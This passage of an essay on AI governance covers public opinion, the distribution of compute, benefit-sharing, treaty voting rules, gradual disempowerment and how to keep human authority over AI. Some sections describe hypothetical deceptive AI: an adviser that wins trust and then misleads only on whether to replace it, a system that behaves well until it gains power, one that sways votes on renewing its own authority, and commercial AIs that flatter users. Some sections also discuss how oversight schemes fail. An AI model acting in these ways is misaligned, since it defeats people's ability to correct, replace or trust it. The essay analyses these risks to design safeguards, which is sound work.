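Polls also don't settle who should make the rules. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly eight in ten Americans consider regulation urgent, yet they trust independent experts more than the federal government or the industry. Trust varies greatly between countries. In a study KPMG published in 2023, 86 per cent of people in China and 70 per cent in India were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49 per cent in the United States and 45 per cent in Britain. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, thinks polls can only broadly indicate how people might judge a proposal. An assembly can at least ask its members to weigh a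 specific plan against its drawbacks.

Even if a clear majority of the public wants an AI law, Congress may not pass one. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, partly because of anger about AI. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto from Trump would take 67 there and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a strong AI law, overriding a veto would require 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks incident reporting and whistleblower protection could perhaps win that many Republican votes, but strict limits on development could not at today's level of concern.

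### Countries without frontier developers

The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). The table compares these shares with the seats each would have in a 100-member assembly drawn in proportion to population.

| | Share of AI compute | Seats out of 100 |
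| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 75% | about 4 |
| China | 15% | about 17 |
| European Union | 5% | 5 or 6 |
| Everyone else | 5% | about 73 |

An assembly would therefore give most of the votes to people whose countries have almost no influence over frontier AI. This is the main moral argument for it and the main reason the US government might ignore it. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in its first report, in July 2026, that the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies threatens democracy and human rights, and that many developing countries are effectively excluded from decisions about AI.

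Europeans have complained too. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece from the campaign group Eumans, objects to terms set by "a handful of companies and two governments". It points out that under Amodei's plan, developers in democratic countries could slow down only as far as the American lead over China allows. The risk that people in Brazil or Nigeria have to accept would then depend on the size of that lead.

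These countries have some leverage. Some could withhold their part of the chip supply chain, as Trager suggests, but that would hurt their own firms. Countries that make money from the AI race also have a financial reason to let it continue. European technology shares fell by about 2 per cent on the first trading day after Amodei called for pacing, and ASML was among the hardest hit.

Access to customers is easier to restrict, especially if many countries do it together. According to PYMNTS, LaForge and Orr want middle powers to admit only AI products that pass common safety tests, to share testing facilities, and to agree on red lines before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Governments could also purchase jointly, applying Frazier's procurement rule to everything their ministries, hospitals and armies buy. A developer that might ignore one small country's contracts would find it harder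 to give up contracts with forty countries.

If all countries outside the United States and China, including those in the European Union, pooled their AI chips, they would have two-thirds as much computing capacity as China and less than a seventh as much as the United States. Many of those chips belong to private companies, some of them American. The combined capacity would be too small to overtake the leading developers but far more than enough to test their models, which takes much less computing power than training them. Independent testing also needs the most help. The Korea Times reports that nine of twelve leading companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark.

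### Benefits in return for restraint

A halt would affect countries unequally. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a Kenyan university and OpenAI would face the same limits on new training runs, but American companies would keep the powerful models they had already trained. Poorer countries could reasonably suspect that the leading countries wanted to make their advantage permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty caused similar resentment because the nuclear powers still have their weapons.

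Sharing the benefits of AI could make restraint more attractive. Countries that agreed not to host forbidden projects might receive cheap access to existing models, computing power for hospitals and universities, or a share of the profits. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits. A company might, for example, promise a fifth of its annual profits above 1 per cent of the world's yearly output, which is about $115 trillion. If its profits reached 5 per cent of that output, it would owe $920 billion, or about $112 for each person on Earth. That would help the poorest people considerably, but the company would keep more than 80 per cent of its profit.

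A promise to share future wealth from superintelligence is weak because the leading country needs other countries' restraint before it builds the technology and may not need it afterwards. International sharing fell short with Covid-19 vaccines. COVAX, the scheme for sharing them, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that, partly because rich countries had bought so many for themselves. Payments that begin when a country joins are more believable than a share of future wealth.

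Poorer countries get better terms when they hold something that others need. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu virus samples to the World Health Organization because companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later, governments agreed on a system in which countries share samples and manufacturers set aside vaccines or help pay for pandemic preparation. With AI, a poorer country's bargaining power would come mainly from its ability to refuse inspectors or host an undeclared data centre. That power is small today. It grows as better algorithms make dangerous work possible on smaller clusters, so the leading countries have reason to make poorer countries an offer early.

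### Wide membership and quick decisions

Each additional member makes an agreement more legitimate and leaves fewer places to hide a project, but can also slow decisions. If changing a limit requires unanimity and each member independently has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, two members will approve a change 98 per cent of the time, 40 members 67 per cent, and 190 members 15 per cent.

A treaty can allow decisions without unanimity. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, now includes every member of the United Nations. A two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, if it includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. The new limit normally binds everyone about six months later, without ratification by any parliament. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and a fund has paid them more than $4 billion towards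 the cost. However, the chemical industry could sell substitutes, and no substitute for superintelligence would satisfy someone who wants to be the first to build it.

Six months is also too slow for a threshold that a hidden cluster could pass within weeks. A small council could act in an emergency, and the wider membership could cancel its decision later. Citizens' assemblies, which need months, could help set the level of risk the council must work within. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) suggests saving some of that time by funding an expert body to put AI questions to existing assemblies.

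The members could also make it easier to tighten a limit than to relax it. For example, the United States and China could lower the limit on training runs within a day, but need the consent of most other countries to raise it. This would give those countries a say in the decision that exposes them to the greatest danger, without slowing the response to a crisis. The two governments could still ignore a vote they lost, so the rule would protect other countries only as long as both gained more by staying in the agreement than by leaving.

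## Keeping human authority over systems more capable than people

A government that built superintelligence, or let a company build it, would have to supervise a system that outperformed its own experts. Institutions already oversee people who know more than they do. A hospital board cannot perform surgery, but it can ask another surgeon for an opinion, count how many patients die, and dismiss a surgeon who performs badly. These checks would be harder to apply to a superintelligence. The only experts good enough to check its work might be other AI systems, some results would take years to appear, and eventually nobody might be able to do the work without it.

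People could lose control suddenly, if a system escaped its developers or a small group used one to stage a coup. They could also lose it gradually, even if every system did what its operators asked and every official obeyed the law.

### How authority could pass to AI without anyone deciding it

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people largely because they need human work. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, these institutions could keep running while responding less and less to what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of human influence would be global and permanent, and could plausibly lead to human extinction. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

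The process could begin with good advice. Suppose an official who makes yes-or-no decisions is right with probability h, and an AI adviser is right with probability a and makes unrelated mistakes. When they disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

If an official is right 80 per cent of the time and her AI adviser 95 per cent, the adviser is right in 83 per cent of their disagreements. If the adviser is right 99 per cent of the time, that rises to 96 per cent. An official who overrules the adviser will usually be wrong, and may have to explain her decision to an inquiry. She could keep the legal power to reject its advice for years without finding a good reason to use it.

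The formula assumes that the adviser's mistakes are random. A system with its own aims could earn the official's trust with excellent advice on ten thousand routine cases and give bad advice only on whether to replace it.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors and a former team leader at Anthropic, told Wiblin in August 2025 that politicians may gradually become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT. He expects this to go well at first, because politicians with good AI advice would represent their voters better.

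Competition discourages governments from checking that advice. Ten officials who each take 20 minutes to check a recommendation can check 240 in an eight-hour day. If their AI produces 10,000 a day, they can check 2.4 per cent of them, and checking them all would take more than 400 officials. A rival that skipped the checks would act sooner and spend less. If one economy grew by 30 per cent a year because it left most decisions to AI, and another grew by 20 per cent because people reviewed them, the first would double in size relative to the second in under nine years. These numbers are invented, but Duvenaud expects real governments to face the same pressure. He thinks politicians will keep promising human oversight without delivering it.

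Taking decisions back from AI systems becomes harder as people lose practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it in the three months after. The patients were different, so the AI may not explain the whole drop. A ministry could also lose skills by not replacing experienced analysts who leave. If 10 per cent of them left each year, half would be gone in less than seven years.

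People would also lose leverage over governments, which now depend on workers who can strike, taxpayers who earn wages and soldiers who can refuse orders. Duvenaud thinks liberal democracy spread because states needed educated, productive citizens. He thinks a state funded by taxes on AI companies would need them much less. Unemployed people would have more time to protest and AI to help them do it, which he thinks would give governments a reason to restrict protest.

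Living standards could rise even as people's share of income shrinks. Duvenaud imagines a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's. If it were 1,000 times as large and people received 1 per cent of the income, they would still have ten times what the whole world earns now. He expects the danger to come later, when land or energy becomes scarce and people have to compete with machines for it. He says he can't rule out people living comfortably on a small share forever.

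### Whether people would let it happen

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence this way but doubts that everyone would. People would stop earning wages, but those who owned the companies and chips would receive the income from AI. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. The few dozen people running the leading states and companies would still be in charge, and a truthful AI would warn them if they were about to lose power. Because they are few and deal with one another repeatedly, they should be able to agree to stop. Davidson guesses that if researchers solve the technical problem of alignment, a world in which everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

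Much of the disagreement is about whom an aligned system would serve. If a government's AI served the state as an institution, ministers might do little except sign its decisions. An AI that served the president personally would keep one human in charge, but the country would no longer be a republic. Ownership also gives less protection than Davidson suggests, because someone with savings but no job depends entirely on courts and police to keep those savings.

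Duvenaud compares the future owners of the machine economy to kings, who once held nearly all the power in their countries and ended up as figureheads. But English kings lost their power partly by force. Parliament executed Charles I in 1649 and replaced James II four decades later. Both kings saw what was happening and resisted, but other people had already gained enough power to defeat them.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that accounts of gradual disempowerment depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and include only feedback that makes matters worse. But people act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can ruin a healthy bank, and the expectation of superintelligence could likewise cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the technology exists.

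The American elections of November 2026, in which anger about AI helped the Democrats win large majorities, support Davidson's view. But opposition may come too late if voters notice the problem only after officials have forgotten how to govern without AI. Davidson would leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment until its effects appear, when people will understand them better and have powerful AI to help. Waiting is reasonable for unemployment, which governments measure every month, but riskier for lost expertise, since a ministry may discover the loss only when its AI fails.

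Davidson makes his best case for the theory by imagining about 20 frontier companies competing for customers, and he finds it more convincing than he expected. The companies' AI systems don't seek power, but they flatter users and play down long-term risks because people prefer that. Truthful AI is available, but most people don't want it. Davidson argued earlier that leaders would ask a truthful adviser and act on its warning. That argument is less reassuring if leaders have the same preferences as other customers.

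### Decisions reserved for people

A law could list decisions that only a person may make, such as launching a nuclear weapon, imprisoning someone or changing the constitution. Companies could adopt similar lists. Amodei, for example, says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

Reserving decisions for people works only if they receive honest information and have time to think about it. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and the system supplied most of their reasons for firing. They authorised the shot, which killed both airmen.

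If the AI is misaligned, reserving a decision for a human official still forces it to deceive someone before it can act, which leaves a chance of discovery. This protection disappears if the official approves everything. A useful rule would require evidence from outside the AI system, set a minimum time for the decision unless an emergency rules one out, and make refusal the default. It would also protect officials who refuse and turn out to be wrong, because otherwise officials will soon learn to approve.

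### What Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen

The United States and China may have agreed to reserve military decisions for humans when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding on CNBC the next day. According to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), he said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions. "SI" here means AI of every kind.

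The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes a narrower version from Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This version might not cover a drone choosing a single target, which his first version could.

VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did sign up to a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews. China's official news agency, as quoted by Rediff (2026), reported that Xi told Trump their countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", which is much vaguer than a rule about military decisions. The specific understanding therefore rests on Bessent's account, and he did not explain what makes an operation major or how either government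 would check the other.

Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published this in their summaries of the meeting. It was not a treaty and had no inspections either. But it concerned one easily recognised decision, and "control" is a stronger word than "involved", which could describe an officer who presses a button when a machine prompts him. If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more of warfare but in much weaker wording.

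Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a war. Working through such scenarios together would be a practical next step for the two governments. For each decision, they could write down who must make it and what that person must see first, without revealing how their models work.

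### Delegation in stages

An agency could start by giving AI small tasks and checking every result, then check only a sample, and later assign larger tasks. Each stage would need conditions for moving forward and for going back. OpenAI has proposed a partly similar approach, with limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people that would rise as safeguards improved. Reversible delegation would also need rules for lowering those limits when confidence falls.

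This approach assumes that good behaviour in small tasks predicts good behaviour in large ones. An agency can test this for ordinary mistakes by checking a sample of the system's decisions. About 3,000 similar decisions without a serious error would be good evidence that the rate of serious errors is below one in a thousand. Sampling would not detect a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to do otherwise. Such a system would pass every stage and become more dangerous as it gained authority.

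The agency could limit the damage by staying able to do the work without the AI. It would need trained people, equipment that works without the AI, and regular practice, much as hospitals test their backup generators. A tax office might process returns without AI for one week every year. That would be expensive, and an agency under pressure to save money would be tempted to skip it. But if nobody can run the service for a week without the AI, the government no longer has a real choice about keeping the AI.

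### Advisers that check one another

A minister could ask AI systems from several developers the same question, or ask one to find faults in another's answer. Davidson goes further and suggests giving every citizen an AI that represents their political interests.

The safeguard works well only if the advisers fail independently. Suppose each of k advisers would miss or conceal a danger with probability q, and there is also a probability c that a shared flaw makes them all fail together. The chance that none of them raises the alarm is

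c + (1 − c) × qᵏ

If a minister consults three AI advisers, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing and no shared flaw, the chance that all three fail together is 0.1 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of a shared flaw that makes them all fail raises this to about 5.1 per cent, and adding more advisers would barely reduce it. Shared flaws are likely because developers use similar methods and data, and some train their models on the outputs of others. When all the advisers have the same flaw, the minister may be worse off than with a single adviser, because their agreement looks like confirmation.

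If one AI adviser warns that a plan is dangerous and two say it is safe, the minister may not understand the argument well enough to judge which is right. The government could delay whenever the advisers disagree, but then a single dishonest or faulty adviser could block any plan. It makes sense to accept that risk for irreversible decisions and to follow the majority on the rest.

Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* discusses a related plan from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, who hopes that aligned AI systems can monitor the others and stay ahead of them. Zvi replies that even this plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

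### Authority that expires

A legislature could give an AI system authority over, say, the electricity grid for two years. People would then take the job back unless lawmakers voted to renew the arrangement. Supporters of delegation would have to justify it at each renewal, whereas under a permanent grant, opponents would have to build a majority for repeal.

Expiry dates are easy to extend, though. When Congress widened the government's surveillance powers after the 11 September 2001 attacks, it set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It postponed the deadline and then made 14 of the provisions permanent in March 2006. An AI system that ran the grid well would probably be renewed as easily, particularly if the engineers who used to run the grid had retired.

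Time limits work only if the AI accepts losing its authority and does not influence the vote on renewal. A misaligned system could do lasting damage before the deadline, or present the evidence in a way that made renewal seem necessary. Lawmakers should therefore get their evidence from people and systems with no part in running the service, and require a recent demonstration that the service can operate without the AI. They could also stagger the expiry dates, because if every grant expired on the same day, refusing to renew them would shut down the country.

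### The dispute over handing over on purpose

In November 2026 the heads of the leading companies began to argue publicly about whether people should hand over authority at all. Meta's Alexandr Wang published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving" on 22 November. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he finds it hard to imagine people controlling a system 1,000 times smarter than they are in every field. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and called for technology that gives everyone more agency. He also criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and think the only problem is how to build it safely.

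Wang thinks the whole industry would have to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he did not say whether Meta is on that path. He pointed to Mark Zuckerberg's call for developers to use most of their compute for serving customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. That might slow the handover of AI research to AI, but it would do little about gradual disempowerment, because the ministries and companies that rely on AI advice are among those customers.

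Later that week Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that many people at Anthropic held the opposite view. According to the summary in Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, some employees associated with Amodei agreed that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it.

Amodei denied believing anything of the kind. In NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he notes that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He argues that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-government for efficiency, and that the same applies to government by AI.

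Amodei is often happy to automate specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but not governing. The distinction is clear at the extremes, but much of governing consists of specific tasks. An AI could draft a law, rank hospital patients or choose which companies to inspect, each from start to finish. A government could automate each of these tasks for good reasons and end up with AI governing, which Amodei rejects.

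Davidson defends handing control to a superintelligence if it is aligned. He writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that a superintelligence that wanted what was good for them could handle many difficult problems better. He says withholding control from it "could be a grave mistake", and compares leaving big decisions to people in such a world to leaving them to a ten-year-old. He would want strong evidence of deep alignment first, and he expects people to keep their wealth and formal positions, which they could use to demand decisions that are good for them.

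Davidson's case is most convincing where people agree on the aim. If an AI-run hospital saved many more patients, keeping human managers in charge on principle would lead to more deaths. His case is weaker where people disagree about what they want, because people would still have to choose which goals a more capable AI should pursue. Nobody can yet provide the evidence of alignment that he requires. Most of the benefits he describes would also come from authority that people could take back, so his argument supports broad delegation much better than a permanent transfer.

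It is unclear whether delegation on that scale would stay reversible. Zvi thinks most AI companies and their leaders have no better plan than a handover, though they know people don't want one. He knows of no alternative that is both stable and less bad, apart from not building superintelligence. Altman comes close to accepting this conclusion in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, where he says the need for people to stay in control "should ultimately constrain AI progress". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* adds that he wants companies to guard against accidental as well as deliberate transfers of control, and to take competitive pressure into account.

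Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that this debate starts too late, because any legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build superintelligence, and Amodei has already made that choice for everyone else. The objection applies equally to Altman and Wang. If the public had no say in creating superintelligence, it would have good reason to doubt that it could later take authority back.

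### Choices that cannot be undone

Losing authority over AI systems matters most when the decisions that follow are permanent. In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. People would have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, including how to handle new weapons, who may claim resources beyond Earth, and how to treat digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. MacAskill and Moorhouse say people cannot always leave these decisions to future AI, because some will have to be made before any system is both wise and trustworthy enough to help.

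Giving AI systems the right to vote would be hard to undo. If each copy of a model could vote, a developer running 200 million copies could outvote everyone who voted in the 2024 US election, about 155 million people. The copies could then block any attempt to withdraw the right. Giving an AI system a legal veto over its own replacement would be just as hard to undo.

Governments could agree to put off such decisions. For example, they might refuse for 30 years to recognise claims on other star systems, or to let AI systems vote. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is an encouraging precedent. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent and three of the claims overlapped, but the treaty froze the dispute without requiring anyone to give up a claim. This was easy to agree to because there was little money to be made in Antarctica. A country that expected a decisive advantage from space or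 from AI-run armed forces would have much more to lose by waiting.

Waiting can also do harm. If some AI systems can suffer, a 30-year delay in protecting them might affect billions of them. Governments could reduce that harm by banning cruelty to AI systems now and leaving votes and property rights for later.

Duvenaud still prefers to keep people in charge first, since they can later choose to create other beings if they decide those beings deserve the future more. Wiblin raised the possibility that some things are valuable whether or not any human agrees, and that machines might achieve them without us. Duvenaud accepted that this could happen in principle but called it a strange corner case, because if people had died out, something else would probably have gone badly wrong.

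The case for postponing a decision depends on people judging better later. They may not if they spend the intervening years taking advice from a system that benefits from a particular answer. They may also find the decision hard to reopen. In 1991 the Antarctic Treaty countries banned mining, and from 2048 any country with a vote can ask for a review. But lifting the ban would require ratification by every country that had a vote in 1991, so any one of them could keep it in force. A similar rule would make a pause on handing power to AI very hard to weaken, but it could also make the pause permanent unintentionally.
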